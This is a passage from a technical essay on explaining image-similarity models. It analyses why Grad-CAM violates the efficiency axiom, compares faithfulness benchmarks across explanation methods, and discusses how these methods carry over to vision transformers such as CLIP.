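This needs no ReLU and has no upper limit. Multiplying the values in the worked example by 15 changes the positions to (30, 0) and (0, 30). The cosine is still 0.707 and the correct Grad-CAM coefficients are still 0.354 and −0.354. The mismatched gradient gives coefficients of 15 and 0, and the inefficiency is 14.3.

This explanation requires only realistic vector lengths. If the average similarity were 0.7, ResNet50's pooled vectors would need a length of about 22 to give an inefficiency of 14.9. Over 2,048 channels, that length corresponds to a root-mean-square value of about 0.5 per channel, which is not unusual for activations after a ReLU.

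It would also explain why one architecture can have several values. Training determines how long the vectors are, and training objectives differ in how much they reward length. An ImageNet classifier multiplies the pooled features by class weights, so longer vectors produce more confident predictions. MoCo v2 passes the features through a small extra network and scales the result to length 1 before comparing it with other images, so its objective doesn't reward long vectors in the same way. The vectors from two ResNet50s could therefore differ many times over in length and still work equally well with cosine similarity, which ignores length.

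Leaving out the normalisation altogether would have a similar effect. If the Grad-CAM gradient came from the inner product, as Zhu et al. and Barkan et al. recommend for better heatmaps, the coefficients would sum to the cosine multiplied by the lengths of both vectors. An inefficiency near 15 would then require much shorter vectors, each with a length of about 4.7 at a similarity of 0.7. In that case, the inefficiency would be large mostly because the coefficients divide up an inner product while v(N) − v(∅) is computed from a cosine.

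### A map from another layer

The limit of 1 applies only to a non-negative map taken just before GAP. Code is most likely to break this condition by accident with DenseNet121. In torchvision, a library of PyTorch models, DenseNet's "features" module ends with batch normalisation, and the last ReLU comes after it. Code that takes the module's output therefore gets a map with negative values.

If the model then applies the ReLU before pooling, Grad-CAM can assign large coefficients to positions that don't affect the score. Suppose a channel has the value 3 at one position and −9 at another. The ReLU turns the −9 into 0, so small changes to it don't affect the score and its gradient is zero. Grad-CAM averages this zero with the gradient at the first position and multiplies both values by the result. The −9 therefore gets a coefficient three times as large as the 3 does, with the opposite sign,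 though only the 3 contributes to the score. If the −9 were −900, the score would be the same but the coefficient would be a hundred times larger, so the sum has no upper limit.

If the model instead pools the negative values directly, the map before ReLU still sums to zero, because cosine similarity doesn't depend on vector length. But positive and negative values can nearly cancel in the average, making the pooled vector much shorter than the vectors at individual positions. Grad-CAM divides by this short length, so the sum after ReLU can again exceed 1.

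This could account for DenseNet121's 12.8 but not easily for ResNet50's 14.9. The last block of a standard ResNet50 ends with a ReLU, so the map entering the pooling layer is non-negative. The same problem would arise only if the experiment used the output of the last convolution inside that block, before batch normalisation and the addition of the block's input. Some Grad-CAM implementations use that output because the usual advice is to use the last convolutional layer.

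### Telling the explanations apart

The code for the experiment would show which layer it used and what it summed. Without it, three changes to a reimplementation would separate the candidates:

- *Double every value in the feature map before the head.* The cosine stays the same. The inefficiency should roughly double if one vector length fails to cancel, but should not change if the cause is a sum over positions or pixels.
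- *Use images of 448 by 448 pixels.* The grid grows to 14 by 14, so summing the gradients multiplies the map by 196 instead of 49. Each cell still covers 1,024 pixels, so the factor from summing over pixels stays the same.
- *Print the sum before ReLU.* For a map taken just before GAP, it should be zero apart from rounding. Any other result means that the gradient isn't that of the cosine, or that it doesn't belong to the map that the code multiplies it by.

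The large values may have more than one cause. For instance, DenseNet121's value could come from its missing ReLU and ResNet50's from an uncancelled length, in which case the similarity between 12.8 and 14.9 would be a coincidence.

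## Does a large inefficiency make an explanation wrong?

A large inefficiency means the coefficients are wrong as amounts, but the map may still rank the regions correctly. In the bird example, the Shapley values were 0.40 for the head and 0.20 for the wings. Multiplying both by 25 gives 10 and 5, which sum to 15 instead of 0.60. The inefficiency is 14.4, close to what Hamilton and colleagues report for Grad-CAM on ResNet50. The head still has twice the credit of the wings, and the heatmap looks the same. Swapping the original values, so that the head gets 0.20 and the wings get 0.40, gives an inefficiency of zero but the wrong ranking.

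The inefficiency is also easy to remove afterwards. If the coefficients sum to T, multiplying each one by (v(N) − v(∅))/T gives the right total. This preserves the ranking unless T and v(N) − v(∅) have opposite signs, which reverses it. Scaling doesn't work for a map that sums to zero, such as Grad-CAM's before the ReLU, but adding the same amount to every coefficient makes any map, even one of random numbers, satisfy the efficiency axiom without changing its ranking.

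Hamilton and colleagues have a better reason to care about the axioms. Methods such as Kernel SHAP converge to the Shapley values as they take more samples, so their violations shrink towards zero, while Grad-CAM's remain because it doesn't converge to those values. A persistent violation therefore shows that a method is computing something other than the Shapley values, but its output may be those values multiplied by a constant or a map that credits the wrong regions.

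### Credit for a region that the model ignores

Hamilton and colleagues construct a case in which Grad-CAM does credit the wrong regions. The head sets the left half of y's feature map to zero before pooling:

$$d(x,y)=\cos\bigl(\mathrm{GAP}(x),\,\mathrm{GAP}(y\odot M)\bigr)$$

M is 0 on the left half of the grid and 1 on the right half, and ⊙ multiplies the two grids entry by entry. The left positions can't affect the score, so they should get no credit under the dummy axiom. IG SAM and Kernel SAM satisfy the axiom here, but Grad-CAM highlights positions on the left.

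A grid with one position on each side shows why. Suppose the left position has the values (3, 0), the right has (2, 2), and the other image's pooled vector is (1, 0). The model counts only the right position, so y's pooled vector is (1, 1) and the cosine is 0.707. The gradient is (0.177, −0.177) at the right position and zero at the left. Grad-CAM averages these, which gives channel weights of 0.0884 and −0.0884 for both positions. The left position, which the model ignores, then gets 3 × 0.0884 = 0.265, while the right position gets 0 because its two channels cancel.

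The total wouldn't show that the Grad-CAM map credits the wrong position. With a background of (0, 1) at both positions, v(∅) is 0 and the credits should sum to 0.707. Multiplying the map by 2.67 gives that sum but leaves all of it on the left, while the correct credits are 0 for the left and 0.707 for the right.

This error requires a head that treats positions differently, as many face recognition networks do, because plain GAP gives every position the same gradient. The error can occur with ordinary heads too. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a classifier similar to VGG that could not use the lower part of the image, and still found positive scores there. They report that most CAM-based methods can make this mistake.

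The two experiments differ in that Hamilton and colleagues mask part of the feature map, and features on the right can still depend on pixels from the left half of the image. A method that masks pixels could therefore correctly give some credit to the left half.

### Blurring the regions that rank highest

To find misplaced credit, one has to alter the image and see how the score responds. Hamilton and colleagues do this as follows:

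1. For each validation image in Pascal VOC, pick a random object class that covers more than 5% of the pixels. Then find the most similar training image that contains the same class, using MoCo v2's features.
2. Compute the heatmap for the validation image.
3. Blur the image with a 25 by 25 pixel kernel, and replace the 30% of pixels that the heatmap ranks highest with their blurred versions.
4. Record how far the cosine similarity to the training image falls.

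The average fall is called "faithfulness", and higher is better. It depends only on which pixels rank in the top 30%, so multiplying the map by a positive constant does not change it. In this table, the first number in each cell is for Pascal VOC and the second is for MS COCO.

| Method | DenseNet121 | MoCo v2 | ResNet50 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBSM | 0.18 / 0.18 | 0.22 / 0.25 | 0.11 / 0.10 | 0.14 / 0.14 |
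| Partition SHAP | 0.26 / 0.24 | 0.30 / 0.37 | 0.16 / 0.14 | 0.16 / 0.15 |
| LIME | 0.23 / 0.22 | 0.28 / 0.33 | 0.14 / 0.12 | 0.15 / 0.14 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.24 / 0.22 | 0.30 / 0.35 | 0.14 / 0.12 | 0.15 / 0.14 |
| VESM | 0.08 / 0.10 | 0.13 / 0.15 | 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.05 / 0.05 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.12 / 0.12 | 0.19 / 0.23 | 0.08 / 0.07 | 0.09 / 0.09 |
| SAM | 0.12 / 0.11 | 0.21 / 0.24 | 0.07 / 0.07 | 0.11 / 0.10 |
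| IG SAM | 0.20 / 0.14 | 0.25 / 0.24 | 0.11 / 0.07 | 0.14 / 0.10 |
| Kernel SAM | 0.20 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.28 | 0.11 / 0.09 | 0.14 / 0.12 |

On Pascal VOC with ResNet50, Grad-CAM scores 0.08 for faithfulness and SAM scores 0.07, although Grad-CAM's inefficiency is about 30 times as large. On MoCo v2, Grad-CAM has lower inefficiency than SAM (0.46 against 0.53) but also lower faithfulness. Kernel SAM and Partition SHAP both have zero inefficiency on ResNet50, but their faithfulness scores differ (0.11 and 0.16).

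The methods with the lowest inefficiency still tend to score higher. IG SAM and Kernel SAM beat Grad-CAM on all four backbones on Pascal VOC, probably because they follow the cosine over the whole path from background to image. But on MS COCO with ResNet50, IG SAM and Grad-CAM both score 0.07. Hamilton and colleagues report that the standard errors are far smaller than the table's precision, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 0.01. Rounding can still exaggerate such a gap, because the true difference between 0.08 and 0.07 could be almost zero.

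The gap is widest on the bird photographs. On DenseNet121, Grad-CAM scores 0.10 and SAM 0.12, compared with 0.30 for IG SAM and Kernel SAM and 0.38 for Partition SHAP. On the ResNet50 trained with metric learning, Grad-CAM scores 0.14, SAM 0.17, IG SAM 0.41 and Partition SHAP 0.49. SAM's inefficiency on that network is less than a tenth of Grad-CAM's, but its score is only 0.03 higher.

On Stanford Online Products, a set of product photographs, the methods rank in the same order for ResNet50 as on Pascal VOC, with 0.07 for Grad-CAM and SAM, 0.10 for IG SAM and 0.14 for Partition SHAP. Kernel SHAP's score of 0.18 on MoCo v2 may be a misprint, because LIME, which uses the same superpixels, scores 0.27, and Kernel SHAP is at least as good as LIME in every other comparison.

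### What the blurring test favours

The test favours methods that can outline small regions. The top 30% of a 7 by 7 map is about 15 cells, and smoothing between cells doesn't add detail. Partition SHAP can divide the image more finely. LIME and Kernel SHAP have only 50 superpixels, but these follow the edges of objects, so less of the 30% falls on the surroundings. Detail alone isn't enough, since SBSM moves its window 3 pixels at a time but only ties with IG SAM for ResNet50 on Pascal VOC.

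Partition SHAP and Kernel SHAP also benefit from computing their credits with the same 25-pixel blur that the test applies. LIME offers a rough check on this advantage because it fills hidden superpixels with an average colour instead. It scores at most 0.02 below Kernel SHAP on Pascal VOC and MS COCO, so the shared blur seems to matter little, but the two methods also weight their samples differently, which could hide a larger effect. Grad-CAM is at a further disadvantage because it describes the effect of small changes, while the test makes large ones.

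The comparison doesn't include a random map. Blurring a random 30% of the pixels would also lower the similarity, so we can't tell whether VESM's 0.04 on ResNet50 is better than chance.

Scores from different backbones aren't comparable either. Grad-CAM's 0.19 on MoCo v2 is higher than Partition SHAP's 0.16 on ResNet50, but almost every method scores higher on MoCo v2, so the difference probably comes from the networks. The pairs were also nearest neighbours according to MoCo v2, so that model may start from higher similarities. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes the same problem for classifiers with differently calibrated outputs, and normalises the scores before comparing them. Here, one could divide each drop by v(N) − v(∅), the drop from blurring the whole image.

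A single cut-off at 30% ignores the order within the top 30%, while insertion and deletion tests use the whole ranking. These tests also ignore scale. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), insertion uses a blurred image as the filler and deletion uses zeros. This difference alone can make a method do well on one test and badly on the other.

*MorphoSHAP* (2026) addresses the problem of resolution by adding and removing each method's own units, such as whole superpixels or shapes, instead of single pixels. This avoids penalising a method for having large units, but it tests each method on a different set of altered images.

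### Testing which regions match

For second-order explanations, Hamilton and colleagues start from an object that a human annotator outlined in one image and use the table to find the matching pixels in the other image. They keep as many of these pixels as the real object covers and hide everything else in both images. The remaining similarity is the second-order faithfulness, and higher is again better.

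They also compare the pixels found with the human outline of the matching object. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together, and mIoU is its mean. The table lists second-order faithfulness, then mIoU, for Pascal VOC. It has no row for Grad-CAM, which Hamilton and colleagues tested only as a first-order method.

| Method | DenseNet121 | MoCo v2 | ResNet50 | VGG11 |
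|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBSM | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.69 / 0.57 | 0.74 / 0.55 | 0.68 / 0.54 |
| LIME | 0.54 / 0.68 | 0.74 / 0.70 | 0.77 / 0.67 | 0.71 / 0.68 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.54 / 0.67 | 0.74 / 0.69 | 0.77 / 0.66 | 0.71 / 0.67 |
| SAM | 0.48 / 0.68 | 0.72 / 0.70 | 0.74 / 0.69 | 0.69 / 0.72 |
| IG SAM | 0.48 / 0.68 | 0.70 / 0.70 | 0.74 / 0.66 | 0.69 / 0.73 |
| Kernel SAM | 0.49 / 0.67 | 0.71 / 0.69 | 0.74 / 0.65 | 0.70 / 0.70 |

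LIME and Kernel SHAP preserve the most similarity on every backbone, but the feature-map methods find the object about as well, and better on VGG11. On MS COCO, IG SAM has the highest mIoU on all four backbones, at 0.63 to 0.67, compared with 0.62 for LIME. A 7 by 7 grid is therefore good enough to transfer a label from one photograph to another.

Efficiency doesn't predict the results of this test either. Kernel SAM's second-order inefficiency on MS COCO is 0.00, yet its mIoU with ResNet50 is 0.48, the lowest of the six methods. SAM has a higher inefficiency, 0.07, but also a higher mIoU, 0.63.

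Hamilton and colleagues point out that mIoU doesn't directly measure explanation quality. As in the tests with boxes around birds, a correct map overlaps poorly with the object if the model relies on something else. Second-order faithfulness avoids that problem, but its scores can't be compared across backbones. With LIME, ResNet50 keeps a similarity of 0.77 and DenseNet121 only 0.54, although LIME scored lower on ResNet50 in the first-order test. Both results would follow if ResNet50's similarities vary less from one image to another.

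### Later tests for pairs

*Visualizing and Understanding Contrastive Learning* (Sammani, Joukovsky and Deligiannis, 2022) adapts insertion, deletion and average drop (the loss in score when the model sees only the highlighted regions) to pairs of images. The simultaneous version of each test alters both images together, 224 pixels at a time. The conditional version alters one image while the other stays whole, then swaps their roles and averages the results. It takes twice as long but doesn't assume that the two images' explanation maps highlight matching points.

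They tested five models on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. These are some of the conditional results for SimCLRv2, a ResNet-50 trained to recognise altered copies of the same picture:

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Average drop (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding squares in one image | 0.611 | 0.217 | 0.295 |
| Hiding rectangles in both images | 0.602 | 0.278 | 0.612 |
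| Grad-CAM without averaging the gradients | 0.623 | 0.236 | 0.287 |
| Pixels multiplied by their gradients | 0.558 | 0.102 | 0.931 |

The pixel gradients have by far the best result for deletion and the worst for the other two. Gradient maps tend to be noisy. A likely reason is that deleting scattered pixels damages textures all over the image, while showing only those pixels leaves nothing the model can recognise. Ranking methods by deletion alone would therefore be misleading.

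Sammani and colleagues proposed hiding rectangles in both images as a better method than hiding squares in one, but found that it did worse. They attribute this to the test, because every pixel in a hidden rectangle gets the same score, which makes the order within it arbitrary and flattens the curve. They proposed the method because context can make up for a missing part. For example, when SBSM hides one wheel of a car, the other wheel can make up for it. The blurring test of Hamilton and colleagues has the same limitation.

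They also chose not to score the maps by whether they locate the object, since the model may match images by something other than the object. In 50 pairs of different objects that shared a texture, their explanations pointed to the texture 64% of the time.

*Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* has since applied the conditional tests to models that match images with text, and it includes a random map. On OpenAI's CLIP, deleting image patches in random order gives an area under the curve of 20.47, where lower is better. The paper's integrated Jacobians reach 16.33, InteractionLIME reaches 20.25, and Interaction-CAM, a method from Sammani and colleagues, scores 21.04, slightly worse than random. The last two methods rank in the opposite order in a pointing game, which checks whether the highest-ranked patch lies inside the object's box. Interaction-CAM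 succeeds 54.6% of the time and InteractionLIME only 34.9%.

Deletion also creates unnatural images, so the paper adds a test that replaces one object in the caption with a different, plausible one. This keeps the text natural, but no equally simple replacement is available for images. In 100 hand-made examples, the similarity fell in 95.2% of cases, and so did the credit linking the changed words to the object's image region. On a larger set of automatically generated captions, the figures were 89.1% and 74.1%.

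Baniecki and colleagues test whether an explanation predicts the scores of randomly masked inputs. For each input, they add up the coefficients of the visible parts, then use rank correlation to compare these sums with the model's scores. They compare ranks because other methods' coefficients aren't on the same scale as the score. Multiplying all the coefficients by a positive constant doesn't change the result, but their relative sizes still matter. For example, the order of the sums can depend on whether one large region outweighs two small ones. Their insertion and deletion curves run from 0% for a fully masked input to 100% for the original, which makes different models easier to compare.

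In these curves, integrated Jacobians fail to recover the right order, although they did best in the earlier paper's patch-deletion test. One reason may be that the earlier test keeps one input whole, while Baniecki and colleagues remove parts of both. They suggest the method fails because it leaves out the effects of single parts and of pairs within the same input.

A pointing game joins four photographs into a single image and measures the share of credit that links each word to the correct photograph. With four objects in the caption, Shapley values score 0.37, close to the 0.25 for a random map, while a second-order method based on Shapley interactions scores 0.86. Exact Shapley values satisfy efficiency, but they give only one map, which can't show which word matches which photograph. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) applies the same protocol to newer models,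 using 50 photographs from each of ten classes.

*Grad-ECLIP* (2025) measures search results instead of scores. It deletes or restores pixels and records how often the correct match ranks first or in the top five. This is closer to what a user of a search engine cares about, but a region can appear unimportant just because no other item in the collection scores close to the correct match.

### When the total matters

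Efficiency matters when people read the coefficients as amounts. They can say that the wallpaper contributes 0.30 to the similarity between two photographs of chairs only if the coefficients are on the same scale as the score. Rescaling a map corrects the total but may leave the shares wrong. In the two-position example where the Grad-CAM map is 0.354 and 0 after the ReLU, rescaling gives 0.707 and 0, while the Shapley values are 0.801 and −0.094.

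Even efficient coefficients don't divide up the whole score. In the example with the wheel and the grass, they share out only 0.50 of the cosine of 0.95. For integrated Jacobians, with backgrounds a and b and an inner product as the score, the whole table sums to

$$d(x,y)-d(a,y)-d(x,b)+d(a,b)$$

The sum of the entries is close to the score only if the last three terms are close to zero or cancel out. For example, if the score is 0.90, each image has a similarity of 0.50 to the other's background, and the two backgrounds have a similarity of 0.70, then the entries sum to 0.90 − 0.50 − 0.50 + 0.70 = 0.60.

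Comparing coefficients from different pairs also requires a common scale. If the coefficients grow with the length of the image's vector, for example, a region in one catalogue photograph can get twice the credit of a region in another without affecting the similarity more. Scaling each heatmap to its own maximum hides this difference, but it also makes a weak match look as strong as a good one. Comparing coefficients from different models is even harder, because v(N) − v(∅) differs between models even when both explanations are efficient.

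*Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) uses explanations for search, where their scale could affect the results. It turns each pair's explanation into a vector and looks for other pairs that are similar for the same reason, ranking them by the dot product of these vectors. In the paper's examples, this finds pairs that share the same concepts, while searching for pairs with a close cosine similarity often finds images that only look alike overall. But a dot product grows with the length of the vectors, so a pair with inflated coefficients could rank too high.

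Fixed thresholds have the same problem. A rule that flags every match where the background contributes more than 0.05 would flag far too many matches if the coefficients were 20 times too large. The result would be the same at any scale if the rule instead flagged matches whose highest-ranked region lies in the background.

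## What changes when the backbone is a vision transformer?

Hamilton and colleagues tested only convolutional networks, so their results may not hold for vision transformers such as CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Methods that only query the model run on these networks unchanged. Methods that use a feature map need a substitute for it, and which substitutes work depends on how the model turns its patches into one vector.

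### Tokens instead of a feature map

*Case-Enhanced Vision Transformer* (2024) describes the standard vision transformer design. The model cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector called a token, and adds a position embedding that encodes where the patch was. Many models also add a class token, which doesn't belong to any patch. All the tokens pass through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer and a small network that processes every token separately. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, CLIP's ViT-B/32 has a 7 by 7 grid of patch tokens and ViT-B/16 has a 14 by 14 grid.

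Attention moves information between tokens. From each token, the layer computes a query, a key and a value, and then

$$A=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right),\qquad O=AV$$

Here d_h is the length of each query. The weights in row i of A sum to 1, and the output for token i is the average of all the values, weighted by that row. Several heads do this in parallel, each with its own weights. A skip connection then adds the result to the token's previous vector.

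After the last block, the model still has to produce a single vector, and this step determines which of the earlier formulas apply:

| How the model produces its vector | SAM on the final patch tokens | Gradient at the final patch tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the patch tokens, then inner product | Exact | Same at every position |
| Average of the patch tokens, then cosine | Ignores changes in length | Same at every position |
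| Class token | Doesn't apply | Zero |
| Extra attention layer, as in SigLIP | Doesn't apply | Differs between positions |

One backbone can appear in more than one row. DINOv2, for example, outputs a class token and patch tokens, and users can compare images by either the class token or the average of the patch tokens.

Averaging the final patch tokens makes them equivalent to the positions of a convolutional feature map. A linear projection after the average doesn't affect SAM's exactness, because we can apply the projection to each token before averaging. A normalisation step after the average does affect exactness, because it divides by a quantity that depends on all the patches.

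Even with averaging, tokens can have negative values, unlike ResNet50's feature maps, so the limit of 1 on Grad-CAM's sum after ReLU doesn't apply. Suppose two tokens are (50, 1) and (−50, 1), and the other image's vector is (1, 1). The average token is (0, 1) and the cosine is 0.71. Grad-CAM gives the tokens 17.7 and −17.7, so the sum after ReLU is 17.7. An inefficiency as large as the 14.9 that Hamilton and colleagues report for ResNet50 could therefore arise on a transformer without any mistake in scaling.

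### When only the class token reaches the score

*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) points out that a classifier with a class token passes only that token to its head. The gradient is therefore zero at every final patch token, and a Grad-CAM map computed there is blank. The same holds for a similarity model that compares class tokens.

Kernel SAM doesn't use gradients, but it would fail too. Replacing the final patch tokens with background never changes the score, so every patch gets zero credit. If the class token stays in place, v(N) and v(∅) are also equal, so the inefficiency is zero and the explanation satisfies the efficiency axiom, even though it contains no information about the image.

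The user therefore has to go back to an earlier point in the network. Chefer and colleagues found that Grad-CAM worked best on the last attention layer. They took the class token's row of attention weights, which has one value per patch, and treated the heads as channels.

Another option is to explain the score in terms of the tokens that enter the last block. But by then the class token has collected information from the patches in every earlier block, and the skip connection carries it forward. Suppose the score is an inner product of 8, of which 6 comes from what the class token already contained and 2 from what it collects in the last block. A map of the patch tokens can divide up only the 2. Counting the class token as another part would account for the other 6, but would not assign them to any location in the image.

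### A token may not represent its own patch

A convolutional network computes the value at a grid position from a window around the matching patch, whereas a single attention layer in a transformer can move information between any two patches. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* therefore cautions that tokens inside the network are not strictly tied to the input at their position. Walmer (2023), in *Teaching Matters*, describes attention heads that consistently attend to the neighbouring token in one direction. If such heads dominated a layer, a heatmap read from that layer's output could be shifted by one patch.

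Suppose an image has two patches, a bird and empty sky, and each token is a single number, 4 for the bird and 0 for the sky. In the last attention layer, the bird's token gives weight 0.2 to itself and 0.8 to the sky, while the sky's token gives 0.9 to the bird and 0.1 to itself. If the values equal the tokens, attention adds 0.8 to the bird's token and 3.6 to the sky's, making them 4.8 and 3.6, with an average of 4.2.

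If the other image's vector is 1 and the background is zero, SAM gives the bird 2.4 and the sky 1.8. These are the exact Shapley values of the final tokens, and they add up to the score of 4.2. But the sky patch contributed nothing to the score, because its original token was already zero. Setting the bird's original token to zero would reduce the score to zero, so the correct credits for the patches are 4.2 for the bird and 0 for the sky.

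Using tokens from an earlier layer reduces this mixing, and it also leaves less of the score in the class token. The cost is that more of the network then lies between the tokens and the score, so a method based on gradients has a more complicated function to approximate. *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* measured the effect for integrated Jacobians on models that compare sentences. The error is the gap between the sum of the attributions and the score, which is the same as inefficiency when the background scores zero:

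| Model and layer | Steps | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| S-MPNet, layer 9 | 50 | 0.005 |
| S-MPNet, layer 7 | 1,000 | 0.002 |
| S-MPNet, shallower layers | 2,500 | Not yet converging |
| RoBERTa, input tokens | 2,500 | 0.01 |

Although the two models are equally deep, 2,500 steps were enough to reach the input of only one. A step count that works for one transformer may therefore not work for another, so the user has to check the sum for each model.

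### Attention maps and attention relevance

The class token's attention weights give one number per patch, so they can be plotted directly as a heatmap. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review, warns that a token can receive high attention without being important to the output. A weight measures how much of a patch's value enters the average, but not whether that value raises or lowers the score.

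Attention rollout combines the attention maps of all B blocks. It averages the heads, adds the identity matrix I to account for the skip connection, and multiplies the results:

$$\text{rollout}=\prod_{b=1}^{B}\bigl(I+\mathrm{mean}_h A^{(b)}\bigr)$$

Rollout treats the network as if the blocks only mixed tokens in fixed proportions. A more basic problem for similarity models is that when a model encodes two images separately, the attention weights for one image don't depend on the other. Raw attention and rollout therefore produce the same heatmap for a necklace whether the other photograph shows a gold ring or another necklace.

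Chefer and colleagues combine the attention maps with gradients and a form of LRP, both of which depend on the output. Their method, attention relevance, has three steps:

1. Give the chosen output a relevance of 1 and pass it back through the layers. Each input j to a layer L receives

$$R_j=\sum_i x_j\,\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial x_j}\,\frac{R_i}{L_i}$$

2. In each block, multiply the relevance of every attention weight by its gradient, set negative products to zero, average over the heads and add the identity matrix:

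$$\bar A^{(b)}=I+\mathrm{mean}_h\bigl(\nabla A^{(b)}\odot R^{(b)}\bigr)^{+}$$

3. Multiply these matrices across all the blocks and take the class token's row.

The formula in step 1 causes problems at skip connections and in attention layers. A skip connection adds two inputs. If they are 1,000 and −999, their sum is 1, and the formula gives them relevances of 1,000 and −999, which have the right total but are far too large. An attention layer multiplies two matrices, and the formula gives each the full relevance, which doubles the total. Chefer and colleagues therefore rescale the two inputs' relevances so that they sum to the output's relevance. In the skip connection example, each input then gets about 0.5.

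They tested the method on a ViT-base classifier by deleting between 10% and 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet image and measuring the area under the accuracy curve. They also compared the heatmaps with human outlines of the objects. All the results are percentages:

| Method | Most relevant pixels deleted first (lower is better) | Least relevant pixels deleted first (higher is better) | mIoU with the object |
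|---|---|---|---|
| Attention relevance | 17.0 | 54.2 | 62.0 |
| LRP, last attention layer only | 19.6 | 50.5 | 57.9 |
| Rollout | 20.1 | 53.1 | 55.4 |
| Raw attention | 24.0 | 45.6 | 46.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.1 | 41.5 | 40.8 |
| LRP through the whole network | 41.9 | 43.5 | 32.9 |

Rollout comes close to attention relevance on the second test, even though it doesn't use the output. Most of the improvement over raw attention comes from the gradients and relevances, not from combining blocks. When Chefer and colleagues applied their method to the last block alone, it still scored 18.0, 52.4 and 59.9.

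The same steps could explain a similarity score by starting from d(x, y) instead of a class output, since none of them requires classes. But step 2 discards evidence against a match, and multiplying by gradients and adding identity matrices changes the total. The final credits are therefore not guaranteed to sum to v(N) − v(∅), even though the relevances in step 1 add up correctly.

### Matching the patches of two images

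*Visualizing Paired Image Similarity in Transformer Networks* (Black, Stylianou and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method for showing which regions contribute to the similarity of two images encoded by a transformer. It also compared a transformer with a ResNet of similar capacity on image retrieval. The two models performed about equally well overall, but the paper reports that the retrieved images and the explanations were quite different. This difference does not necessarily mean that either set of explanations is wrong.

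*Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* groups their method with others that multiply the embeddings of the two inputs pairwise. If the model averages its patch tokens and takes an inner product, multiplying every final token of one image by every final token of the other gives the exact SAM table. If the model uses a class token, these products aren't part of the score.

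The paper tests ITSM, a method related to Black and colleagues', on CLIP models that match images with captions, but doesn't report results for Black and colleagues' method itself. ITSM multiplies the embedding of each word by the embedding of each patch. On OpenAI's ViT-B/16 and photographs from MS COCO, the patch that ITSM ranked highest for an object was inside the object's box 21.4% of the time with the final tokens and 38.1% with tokens from the second-to-last layer. Integrated Jacobians, also applied to the second-to-last layer, reached 79.0%. ITSM probably does poorly with the final tokens because CLIP compares only the class token with the caption, so training never requires the final patch tokens to match the words.

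BiLRP and integrated Jacobians both follow the computation that produces the score. For each entry k of the image vector, BiLRP uses LRP to divide that entry among the parts of the image, and then combines the results for the two images:

$$B_{ij}=\sum_k R^{x}_{ik}\,R^{y}_{jk}$$

*Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* notes that integrated Jacobians, like BiLRP, take the form of a product of two matrices. BiLRP computes these matrices with propagation rules, while integrated Jacobians use gradients averaged along the path from the background to the input.

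Eberle and colleagues demonstrated BiLRP on VGG-16. A typical vision transformer has biases, attention layers and activations other than ReLU, so BiLRP would need new propagation rules and a new proof that the credits add up to the similarity score. Researchers have since applied BiLRP to transformers that compare texts, so the extension is possible.

Integrated Jacobians don't need special rules for attention, but they don't work on every transformer. *Case-Enhanced Vision Transformer* describes a model that stacks the two images into a single input with twice as many channels and returns a score between 0 and 1, so it has no separate image vectors to differentiate. A query-only method could still explain this score, but it would need a new pass through the network for every combination of masks.

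The exact version of integrated Jacobians requires fine-tuning because it changes how the model computes scores. *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* subtracts the background's vector from every text vector and replaces the cosine with an inner product. In a test of how well cosine scores rank sentence pairs by similarity, the best modified model reached a rank correlation of 85.9, compared with 87.6 for the standard version.

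The CLIP paper also applied integrated Jacobians to three of OpenAI's image encoders. On MS COCO, the highest-ranked patch was inside the object's box 76.9% of the time for a ResNet50, 69.1% for ViT-B/32 and 79.0% for ViT-B/16. So transformers aren't always harder to explain with this method, though the networks also differ in how finely they divide the image and how well they recognise objects.

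The same paper proves that Sammani and colleagues' Interaction-CAM is a version of integrated Jacobians with one step and a background of zero. This simplification, which also separates Grad-CAM from integrated gradients, reduced the success rate on ViT-B/16 from 79.0% to 54.6%.

ViT-B/16 divides each photograph into 196 patches, so the table for a pair has 38,416 entries. The CLIP paper shows some of these tables as examples, but the success rates above are for images and captions and don't measure how often the method links the right parts of two photographs.

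### FIxLIP: masking patches and words

FIxLIP, the query-only method of Baniecki and colleagues, fits a quadratic model to the scores of images and captions with random patches and words hidden. If n is the total number of patches and words, it chooses the coefficients that minimise

$$\sum_{S} p^{|S|}(1-p)^{n-|S|}\Bigl(v_2(S)-\beta_0-\sum_{i\in S}\beta_i-\sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq S}\beta_{ij}\Bigr)^2$$

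To get an ordinary heatmap from the result, one adds p times a part's pair coefficients to its single coefficient:

$$\phi_i=\beta_i+p\sum_{j\neq i}\beta_{ij}$$

In the bird example with p = 0.8, the head gets 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.46.

Under these weights, each part stays visible with probability p regardless of the others, so Baniecki and colleagues can draw the masks for the image and the caption separately and score every combination. They use about 2.1 million scores per explanation, which would take only about 1,450 encodings of each input if both had the same number of masks. They note that it is unknown whether the weights for Shapley interactions can be separated in this way, so their Shapley version encodes a new pair for each score and gets only about 131,000 scores in a similar time.

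However, 2.1 million combinations contain less information than 2.1 million independent samples, because each masked image appears in more than a thousand of them. Baniecki and colleagues prove an upper limit on the resulting sampling error. With 1,450 masks per input, this limit corresponds to about 725 independent samples, though the actual error may be much smaller.

Combining masks made the model's part of the computation more than 20 times faster and the whole explanation about 5 times faster. FIxLIP still takes far more computation than first-order gradient methods, which need about a second.

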